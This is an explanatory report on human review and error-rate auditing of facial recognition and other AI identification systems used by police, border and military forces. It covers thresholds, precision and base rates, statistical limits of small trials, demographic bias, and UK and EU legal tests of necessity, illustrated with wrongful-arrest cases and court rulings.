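# Human oversight and error-rate auditing of AI identification systems used by police, border and military forces

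## What identification systems do and who uses them

An AI identification system is software that compares data from a camera or other sensor with stored records, or with categories learned from examples, and reports who a person is or what an object is. Police forces use these systems to identify suspects and find wanted people in crowds, border agencies use them to check travellers, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles, weapons and people in sensor footage. Whoever receives the result may act on it by stopping someone, making an arrest or opening fire.

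In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Face-matching software had linked his photograph to CCTV footage of the burglar. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, reported that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, and that police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists the grounds as false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law.

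Courts, regulators and campaigners make three demands of these systems, and Choudhury's case bears on each. The first is necessity, which means the state must show that it needs the system for a given purpose and that a less intrusive means would not work. The search that produced Choudhury's name covered some 19 million custody photographs. His was among them only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after he was attacked on a night out. The second is a human decision, which means a person must judge the result before anyone comes to harm. Thames Valley Police says its officers compared the images themselves and that the arrest rested on their visual assessment. The third is a count of errors, both wrong matches and missed ones, checked by someone other than the user. The force admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software may have led to his arrest, but an officer saw no need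 to raise the case for wider learning because a strategic review of the technology was already under way.

### How a face search works

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, face search software detects a face in an image, turns the face into a numerical template, and scores the template for similarity against others in a database.

The template is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. A neural network produces it, after training on a very large set of photographs that pushes the templates of one person's pictures close together and those of different people apart. No single number in the list need correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose. To compare two templates, *a* and *b*, a common method treats them as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

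s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical templates score 1, and the score falls as the arrows representing the templates point further apart. Developers can rescale the result, so a score of 0.6 from one product may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The score is also not the probability that the two faces belong to one person. Software used by Florida police rated Jalil Richardson an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that Richardson was jailed although he lived 400 miles away and his time cards recorded him at work during the sale.

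Identification systems report a possible match only when its similarity score reaches a set threshold. According to POST, some police live facial recognition systems use a threshold of 0.6 and disregard anything lower. If a passer-by's closest likeness on the watchlist scores 0.61, an officer receives an alert, but a score of 0.58 produces none. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower threshold flags more innocent people but misses fewer wanted ones, and that the police choose the balance.

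Agencies sometimes change a system's match threshold after first setting it. In laboratory tests, the algorithm behind the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs shared by UK forces, returned more false positives (wrong matches) for some demographic groups. Police leaders kept the same software but raised the threshold, and both false positives and successful matches fell. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, they told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month, after complaints from operational users.

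Some searches apply no similarity threshold. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) from NIST, the US standards institute that evaluates these algorithms, labels a threshold of zero "investigation" and any higher one "identification". In an investigation, the software ranks the database by similarity and returns the top entries, however weak the likeness. A search for someone who is not in the database therefore still returns a list of candidates, all of them the wrong person. ID Tech Wire notes of a later NIST evaluation that even a low threshold shortens that list, leaving less for a human reviewer to look through.

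### One claimed identity, an unknown person, or an object

Unlocking a phone or passing an airport passport gate takes a single comparison. At the gate, the software checks the traveller's face against one photograph to confirm that they are the passport's holder. In a police search, the software compares an unknown face with every record, and each extra record increases the chance that a stranger will look similar enough to match. London's Metropolitan Police scans passers-by against a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records by POST's count, and Wilding and Booth put the figure higher.

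Border agencies do both kinds of matching. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined boarding gates where a face replaces the boarding pass and the software compares each traveller with a gallery of the people expected there. One match can admit a passenger to the aircraft and record a visa-holder's departure from the country. This search is much easier than those the police run, because the gallery is short and almost everyone at the gate belongs in it.

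Developers train an object classifier on labelled pictures of, say, trucks, bags and rifles. For each new image, the classifier scores the categories on a fixed list and reports the most likely one. It can label an object as a truck, but it can't identify it as the truck that left the depot that morning, because it has no record of individual trucks. If an object fits none of its categories, the classifier either doesn't report it or gives it the label of the category it most resembles.

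The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) lists object recognition separately from biometric matching. Its example is a search through hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV for a jacket of a certain colour and style, to trace the route of a person wanted for a violent offence. The software finds matching jackets, but police must infer whether the wearer is the wanted person, and they are responsible for that inference. Armed forces that use classifiers to find targets have a similar problem. A classifier may correctly label a truck, but that does not settle whether an attack on it is lawful, because the truck may be civilian.

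### Live, retrospective and officer-initiated use

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people walking past a camera, usually on a police van or a lamppost, and compares them with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database after the event for a match to a stored image, such as a still from CCTV or doorbell footage. According to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, live use generally looks for people whose names the police already have, so the officer has to confirm that the person in the street is the one on the list, while retrospective use often supplies the first name in an inquiry. Even if that name is right, an investigator still has to connect the person to the crime.

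Officer-initiated facial recognition (UK documents usually say "operator-initiated") uses a phone app. An officer who has already stopped someone photographs them and searches the image on the spot, typically because the person cannot or will not give a name. The government's factsheet, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a barely conscious man who had jumped from a bridge. Officers used the app to identify him and passed his medication details to the ambulance crew.

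All police forces in the UK use retrospective search, as does the National Crime Agency. Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland use only this method, while 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST. South Wales and Gwent Police were the first to use the app, and other forces have since trialled it. Merseyside Police put it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command plans to expand its live scanning at ports for people in breach of deportation orders. Police in Western Australia have run a live trial. American police use retrospective search, and the American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 after wrong matches.

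### The scale of use

UK police forces and the National Crime Agency make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, up from around 250,000 in 2024. Two forces each made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026 and several made fewer than a thousand, according to Biometric Update's account of a November 2026 inspection. Some forces also keep local systems. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Met staff told auditors they search the force's own system first and the national database only if that finds nothing.

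Live scanning covers far more people, nearly all of them of no interest to the police. Forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The Met accounts for much of this. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than 3 million faces, received 2,077 alerts, of which it judged 2,067 correct, and made 962 arrests. Fewer than half of the correct alerts ended in an arrest. Watchlists also include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop, check and let go.

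The number of arrests from live facial recognition varies widely from place to place. Fixed cameras in Croydon, a high-crime borough of south London, did well in a six-month pilot described in Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A trial by London's rail police scanned a similar number of faces but led directly to no arrests, Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The civil liberties group Statewatch gives figures for Essex in its survey *England*.

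| Live deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | over 3,100 | Reuters; Home Office |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | Biometric Update |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 | Statewatch |
| Thames Valley, first months from December 2025 | about 100,000 | 6 | about 16,700 | Wilding and Booth |
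| London rail police trial | over 500,000 | none directly | – | Liang |

These counts come mostly from the forces themselves and do not measure how many of the arrests ordinary policing would have made anyway. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions from live use, although the Home Office says thousands of dangerous criminals have been caught. The Home Office is nonetheless paying for 40 more camera vans on top of an existing ten, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one.

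### Two meanings of "oversight"

Official documents use "oversight" both for the officer who checks a match and for the bodies that check the officer's force. Under a heading about calls for improved oversight, POST's briefing cites advice that people should make the decision to approach a member of the public, which concerns a single alert. The government also acknowledges in its factsheet that "Oversight is fragmented", meaning that responsibility is spread among the data protection regulator, the equality commission, the police inspectorate, the complaints body and others.

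Human review is a person's check of one output before anyone acts on it. In a national database search, a trained operator checks the returned images, then an investigating officer checks them again and weighs the other evidence. After a live alert, an officer on the street compares two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. External oversight is supervision of the force by a court, regulator, inspectorate or legislature. For example, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's live scanning in April 2026, and *Facial recognition in policing*, published by the data protection regulator (the ICO), describes audits of five forces. The government plans a new body with the power to pause deployments.

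Human review and error-rate auditing cannot replace each other. A reviewer comparing two photographs cannot see a pattern across 300,000 searches. Laboratory testing was needed to show that, at certain settings, the national database's algorithm produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. An inspector arrives months later, too late to have prevented Choudhury's detention.

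External overseers also depend on the records that forces keep. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a release from the inspectorate HMICFRS, calls for human judgment in each decision and better supervision of forces. Its inspectors found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that a possible match needs corroborating evidence from outside the software. Forces often lacked the records to show how well their searches worked. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

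## What false positive and false negative rates measure

An identification system's error rate is its number of errors divided by a total, and the choice of total can change the rate several thousandfold. The standard rates treat each use of the software as a search, whether the face belongs to a passer-by or comes from a stored image.

False positive identification rate = searches that return a match for someone not in the database / all searches for people not in the database

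False negative identification rate = searches that fail to return someone in the database / all searches for people in the database

Precision = correct matches / all matches reported

The false positive identification rate matters most to a passer-by who is not on a watchlist, since it is the chance that the software will wrongly flag them. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the person flagged is the one on the watchlist. Testers must know who was in the database to calculate the false positive or false negative identification rate, but they can calculate precision by checking only the matches the software reported.

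Some testers publish the share of people on a watchlist whom the software finds, which is 100% minus the false negative identification rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) does this for a product from Corsight, which supplies Essex Police. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, the software found 89% of the listed volunteers who walked past, so its false negative identification rate was 11%. It wrongly matched about one in 5,700 scans of people who were not on the list.

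The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, also gives figures for a list a tenth as long. The software still finds 89%, but wrong matches fall to one in 57,000. If *p* is the chance that a stranger's face matches any given record, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match among *N* records is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when the result is small. Here *p* is roughly one in 100 million. A false positive identification rate therefore means little without the list length and the threshold.

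In retrospective searches, the operator can choose how many of the top matches to return as well as the threshold (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). A longer list lowers the false negative rate, because the right person may be in eighth place, but it gives the reviewer more wrong faces to reject. With a threshold of zero, the false positive identification rate is 100%.

### Moving the threshold

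Two photographs of the same person usually get a higher similarity score than photographs of two different people, but the ranges overlap. A poor photograph of a man on the watchlist may score lower than a clear photograph of someone who looks like him. Wherever the police set the threshold for a match, some pairs will fall on the wrong side of it. The figures below are invented and describe a crowd of 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist.

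| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 10 | 64% |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 94% |

Better software or clearer photographs can reduce both errors at once by separating the two ranges of scores, but changing the threshold can't. In the Corsight test with an enlarged watchlist of 180,000 faces, three volunteers set off false alerts at a threshold of 55 and none did at 61 or above. At 50, even with a list of 18,000, the false positive rate for the worst-affected group exceeded one in 1,000.

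### Why the same software can be right more or less often

In the middle row of the table, the software finds 90% of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. That gives 18 correct alerts and 10 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 64%. If only two listed people were in the crowd, the software would find 1.8 of them on average and still wrongly flag about 10 others. Precision would fall to about 15%, even though the software had not changed.

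The general formula, with *b* for the base rate (the share of the crowd who are on the list), *T* for the share of listed people found and *F* for the false positive identification rate, is:

Precision = (b × T) / (b × T + (1 − b) × F)

With these values of *T* and *F*, half the alerts are wrong when about one person in 9,000 is on the list. If the proportion is lower, most alerts are wrong.

Base rates vary widely between real streets. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each camera deployment, all at a threshold of 0.64. In Deptford on 27 July, the system produced seven alerts from 2,871 faces. In Leicester Square ten days later, with a watchlist of nearly the same length, it produced one from 28,189. The force recorded all eight alerts as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the Deptford cameras would probably have produced no false alerts, while those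 in Leicester Square would have produced about three, alongside the one correct alert.

The trial by London's rail police is an extreme case. Liang reported that it produced a single alert, which was false. One false alert in half a million faces is a lower rate than the Metropolitan Police has achieved, but the share of alerts that were false was 100%.

Accuracy, meaning the share of all scans that the software gets right, is even less useful. In the invented crowd, a camera that never raised an alert would be correct for 99,980 of the 100,000 people, or 99.98%. The system that finds 18 of the 20 scores 99.99%.

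### Western Australia and London

Police in Western Australia began a live facial recognition trial on 22 June 2026, with cameras on or near marked vehicles. In three months the cameras scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Those eight errors are 0.0009% of the faces scanned and 3.8% of the alerts.

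The trial ended on 31 October. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals as 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine wrong alerts. The force puts the error rate at 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". That is a reasonable estimate of the false positive identification rate, because almost nobody who passed was on a list. The nine errors were 3.1% of alerts, so precision was 96.9%.

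Bill Rowlings, who heads Civil Liberties Australia, rejected the force's calculation and wants errors measured against arrests that end in conviction, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He said the error rate would be 50% if courts convicted only half of the 122 people arrested. But that would measure the strength of the prosecutions. A court may acquit a man whom the software recognised correctly, and his calculation would leave out most of the 146 registered sex offenders whom officers stopped, because police had no reason to arrest them.

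Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre said that each wrong match is a person whom police may stop and question, which is true whatever the error rate. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, replied that all nine cases ended in a conversation, not an arrest.

The number of different people scanned is uncertain. Biometric Update calculated in *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* that the number of scans equalled about 45% of the state's population. The number of people must be smaller, because anyone who walks past twice is counted twice. The force deletes every unmatched template immediately, so it cannot work out how much smaller.

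London's figures are better on both measures. In the year to September 2025, ten alerts proved wrong, or 0.5% of the total. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of the force's annual report, gives a rate of 0.0003% by dividing the ten false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The force's usual threshold was 0.64 and its minimum 0.6, according to Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

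An alert in Western Australia was about six times as likely to be wrong as one in London. The software accounts for only part of this difference. The Australian cameras produced about twice as many wrong alerts per face. They also produced fewer than a third as many correct alerts per face, presumably because fewer people on the police list walked past. At the Perth Royal Show, where the force scanned 223,749 faces, there was one alert for every 15,000 people, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere in the trial.

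Campaigners have long objected to the false alert rate per face. Big Brother Watch (2023) argued that this rate lets the Metropolitan Police overstate the software's accuracy, because it doesn't depend on the number of true matches. Its example was a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 that produced seven false alerts and one genuine one.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, share of faces | Wrong, share of alerts | Source |
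|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 88% | Big Brother Watch |
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | Jacques |
| London rail trial, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% | Liang |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% | Qazinform |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | Western Australia Police Force |

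The campaigners' criticism of the measure still holds, but in London their own preferred measure now gives the police a good result. However, the force itself decides which alerts were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's record for 2026 up to 7 September lists 13 of about 2,400 alerts as false. It lists nearly 40 others as true but "unconfirmed". If all of these were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would rise from 0.5% to about 2%.

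### The misses that nobody records

Police learn of a false positive when an officer speaks to the person or compares the two pictures again. They have no similar way to learn of a false negative. Both forces immediately delete the template of any face that produces no alert, so no record remains of a wanted person whom the software failed to recognise. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 record lists true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but not people missed.

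Suppose the software used in London finds 89% of listed people, as Corsight's did in the laboratory's test. The 2,067 correct alerts in the annual report would then mean that about 2,320 listed people passed the cameras and about 250 went unnoticed. If it finds only 70%, nearly 900 went unnoticed. The published figures would be the same in both cases. The rail police's single false alert is also ambiguous. Perhaps no one on the list came through the stations in six months, or perhaps the software missed everyone who did.

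To count misses, a tester has to know who is walking past. The laboratory used video from five real police deployments in 2022, in which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, had mixed with the crowd. Each wore a numbered badge and was asked to walk past the camera ten times, scanning the badge each time. The watchlist contained their photographs among some 180,000 custody images. The share of volunteers the software found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Wanted people get no such instructions and have a reason to hide their faces, so the software may well miss more of them.

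A miss may benefit a wanted person, but it can harm others, including missing or vulnerable people whom police are trying to find. During its trial, the Western Australia Police Force located ten people to check on their welfare. The force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) warns of more missed identifications among children, people with facial disfigurement and people whose photographs predate a gender transition. For most of these groups, it proposes using recent photographs and monitoring false alerts. Recent photographs should help, but monitoring false alerts will not show whether they did, because the software produces no alert when it misses someone.

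### How little a small count proves

A trial with no errors sounds conclusive, but its value depends on the number of cases. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, the upper bound is:

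p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without an error, then, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

In November 2025 the Home Office tried live facial recognition on passengers at the port of Holyhead in Wales, with a target of no more than 0.1% false alerts. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reported two interventions and no incorrect alerts from about 7,500 faces. When a test produces no false alerts, the 95% upper bound on the false alert rate is about three divided by the number of faces scanned. For the whole trial that is 0.04%, which supports the claim that the system met its target. The first deployment alone was too small to support it. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) records 2,038 faces over three days and ten sailings, which gives an upper bound of 0.15%.

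None of this comes close to demonstrating a rate like London's 0.0003%, and the trial says almost nothing about precision. Two alerts that both prove right leave open the possibility that 78% of alerts are wrong. (The 3/n shortcut fails for so few cases, so that figure comes from solving the equation directly.)

Finding only one error, like finding none, doesn't rule out a much higher error rate when there are few alerts. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reported one wrong alert in 383,356 scans by Essex Police. But those scans produced only 61 alerts, and one error in 61 is compatible with a true share of wrong alerts as high as 7.5%.

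Larger counts narrow the 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the observed count reasonably well. This interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.9% of alerts for the Metropolitan Police's ten errors and from 1.4% to 5.8% for Western Australia's nine. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two forces. Ten false alerts in a year fit an underlying average of between about five and 18, so the 12 that the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives for "last year" is no evidence that the system has become worse.

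### How an average can hide one group's rate

A force's overall false positive rate mostly reflects the largest groups it scans. Suppose the police scan 900,000 people from one ethnic group and 100,000 from another, and the software wrongly flags one in 300,000 of the first and one in 10,000 of the second. It will produce about three wrong alerts in the larger group and ten in the smaller, an overall rate of 0.0013%. The smaller group's rate is nearly eight times that average and 30 times the larger group's rate. Laboratory tests of the UK's national police database found that false positive rates for black and white faces differed more than a hundredfold.

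BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it.

Whether chance could explain this result depends on how many black people walked past the cameras, which the force cannot count because it has deleted their templates. If the software treated everyone alike and half of those scanned were black, eight or more of the ten errors would fall on black people about one time in 18. If 30% were black, it would happen about one time in 600. The mix of people on the watchlist matters too, since a stranger can only match someone who is on it. The force therefore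 cannot support its conclusion with the ten errors alone, without a figure for the make-up of the crowd or the watchlist.

A test can also be too small to find a difference that exists. In the laboratory's Corsight study, the three false alerts at a threshold of 55 were too few to compare ethnic groups, and a significant difference emerged only at 50 and below. At 61 there were no false alerts, but only 111 of the volunteers were black. Repeated walks by one person are not independent cases, so it is safer to count each volunteer once. Dividing three by 111 then gives an upper bound of 2.7% on their false positive rate with the enlarged list of 180,000. For a list of 18,000, the bound would be about 0.27%, still above the one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests as a limit in most deployments.

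A force would need about a million error-free scans of people from one ethnic group to show, from those scans alone, that its error rate for that group was below 0.0003%.

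## Showing that the use is necessary

Using an identification system is necessary only if no less intrusive means would achieve the same aim. Knowing the system's error rate does not establish this. Suppose police want to arrest a man for shoplifting and know where he lives. Facial recognition cameras at his local station would probably find him, but they would not be necessary, because officers could go to his home. If he has no fixed address and every other line of inquiry has failed, the cameras may be necessary. Police would still have to show that the use is proportionate, which here means that catching one shoplifter is worth scanning everyone who uses the station.

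Necessity means something different for armed forces. Military necessity permits whatever force an army needs to defeat its enemy, unless the law of war prohibits it. Soldiers may generally shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep or retreating, without showing that they could not have captured him. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2009 for restraint where capture is plainly possible, but the United States rejects any such duty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, allows police to use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for example to stop an attack. Proportionality also differs, because in war it weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, not to enemy fighters.

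### Necessity in human rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and 45 other states, protects private life. A state may interfere only in accordance with the law, for a listed aim such as preventing crime, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". UK courts apply this last requirement by asking four questions. Is the aim important enough to limit a right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Would a less intrusive measure have served without unacceptably compromising the aim? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community? Lawyers often call all four the proportionality test, but only the third, on less intrusive measures, tests necessity.

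In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 8 to facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and identified him within two days, although nothing in the pictures gave his name. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of his protest.

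Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove they had used it on him. The judges inferred that they had from how quickly police identified him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. They held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that using it against a peaceful protester for a minor offence met no "pressing social need". Russian law allowed police to process biometric data for any offence, however minor.

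The judges found Glukhin's offence too minor to justify the use of facial recognition. This is closer to a ruling on proportionality than on necessity, since they did not ask whether detectives could have found him some other way. They declined to decide whether facial recognition can be justified in general, and accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification.

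### Strict necessity and the EU's closed list

EU law sets a higher standard for biometric data. Under Article 10 of the 2016 directive on data protection in policing, police may process such data to identify someone only where this is "strictly necessary". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a 2023 case about a Bulgarian law that required police to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone charged with an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The court held that the authorities must first establish that they need the data in the particular case and that a less serious interference would not be enough.

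The UK copied the phrase "strictly necessary" into its Data Protection Act 2018, but it has had little separate effect on live facial recognition. In 2019 the High Court held that South Wales Police met the standard for the same reasons that its use of the cameras was proportionate. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, disputed this on appeal, but the judges would not hear the argument because it was not among the grounds of appeal.

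The EU's AI Act goes further, with a closed list of purposes. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
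- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list of crimes includes murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not burglary or ordinary theft. Even for a listed purpose, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and they must limit the time, the area and the people covered.

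Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, including who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and what they would do about it. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must find, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police can use these exceptions only if their member state's law permits them, and a state may impose stricter rules.

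Parts of the list are less restrictive than they look. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat could cover many large events. Retrospective searches fall under a lighter rule, which exempts the first identification of a potential suspect from authorisation if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Putting a name to a face on CCTV, as in Alvi Choudhury's case, is a search of that kind. The Act also excludes defence and national security.

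### The case against South Wales Police

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) remains the leading UK decision. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force with support from the campaign group Liberty, saying its cameras had scanned him twice. On 21 December 2017, police used the cameras on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, with three watchlists totalling 919 entries. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition where Bridges was protesting. The system correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same event the year before, and police took no further action.

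The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of his five grounds.

The main fault was that the rules on deployment left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". One force document allowed a watchlist to include anyone "where intelligence is required", which the judges said could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another listed places where the force had tried the cameras, ranging from concerts to indoor arenas, but set no limit on where it could use them next. The judges suggested that a rule might require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

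This failure also undermined the force's data protection assessment. The force had assumed that the cameras complied with Article 8, so the assessment did not deal properly with the risks created by that wide discretion.

The remaining fault was that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether its software was biased, although public bodies in Britain must consider whether a policy could disadvantage people because of their race or sex. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them wrong, and saw no bias, since about 98% of both the correct and the wrong alerts were for people he classed as "white north European". But he did not know the make-up of the crowds, so he could not calculate error rates for each group. The manufacturer would not release details of the faces used in training. The judges found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software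 was biased, but they did not find that it was.

Bridges lost his proportionality argument. The Court of Appeal called the effect on him negligible, because the system deleted his template almost at once, and held that a negligible effect does not become more serious because other people experience it too. His barrister made no submissions about less intrusive measures, so the court never examined whether officers could have found the same people without the cameras. It declared the past use unlawful but did not ban the technology, and the force could resume using it once it had fixed its rules.

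### The challenge to London's policy

Shaun Thompson volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners out of violence. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge misidentified him as his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail over an alleged assault on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy, and the claimants amended their case to challenge the new version. The force then agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped the original claim.

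On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the challenge to the Metropolitan Police's new policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The policy permits live scanning in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence places a wanted person at a location. Each situation has its own rules about who may go on the watchlist. The judges found that these limits together prevented officers from acting on a whim, and that the policy did not have the faults of the South Wales rules.

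The claimants argued that police could still scan almost any busy part of London. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that 85% of the capital was in a crime hotspot or close enough to one to qualify, and later 62% when he counted only roads and paths. According to the force, the places within hotspots where cameras could actually stand made up 7.6% of London. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, which covered only one part of the policy. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) says that police choose hotspots by crime, not by the number of passers-by.

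A hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime, or for the rate at which crime is rising. Even in the safest district in London, at least a quarter of the areas will always qualify, so calling an area a hotspot does little to show need.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, and necessity is one of them. The policy requires the authorising officer to refuse a deployment if less intrusive methods could achieve the same objective. But that officer belongs to the force that wants the cameras, and the judges saw only a blank copy of the form used to record the decision.

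The policy is in one respect stricter than the Court of Appeal. Under it, scanning is less likely to be proportionate as more people are affected, whereas the judges in Bridges's case refused to multiply a negligible effect on each person by the number of people affected. They left open whether a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two particular deployments, should count everyone affected. Counting everyone could matter, since police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments in the policy's first eight months. A statistician at the equality commission found that correct matches averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine people a deployment from a list of 15,537.

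### From arrests to necessity

The case for live facial recognition usually starts with arrests. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the 173 made with Croydon's fixed cameras, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. To get from there to necessity, the argument needs four premises:

1. The cameras led officers to people they wanted.
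2. Without the cameras, officers would not have caught those people, or not soon enough.
3. No less intrusive method would have worked about as well.
4. The arrests were worth scanning everyone else who passed.

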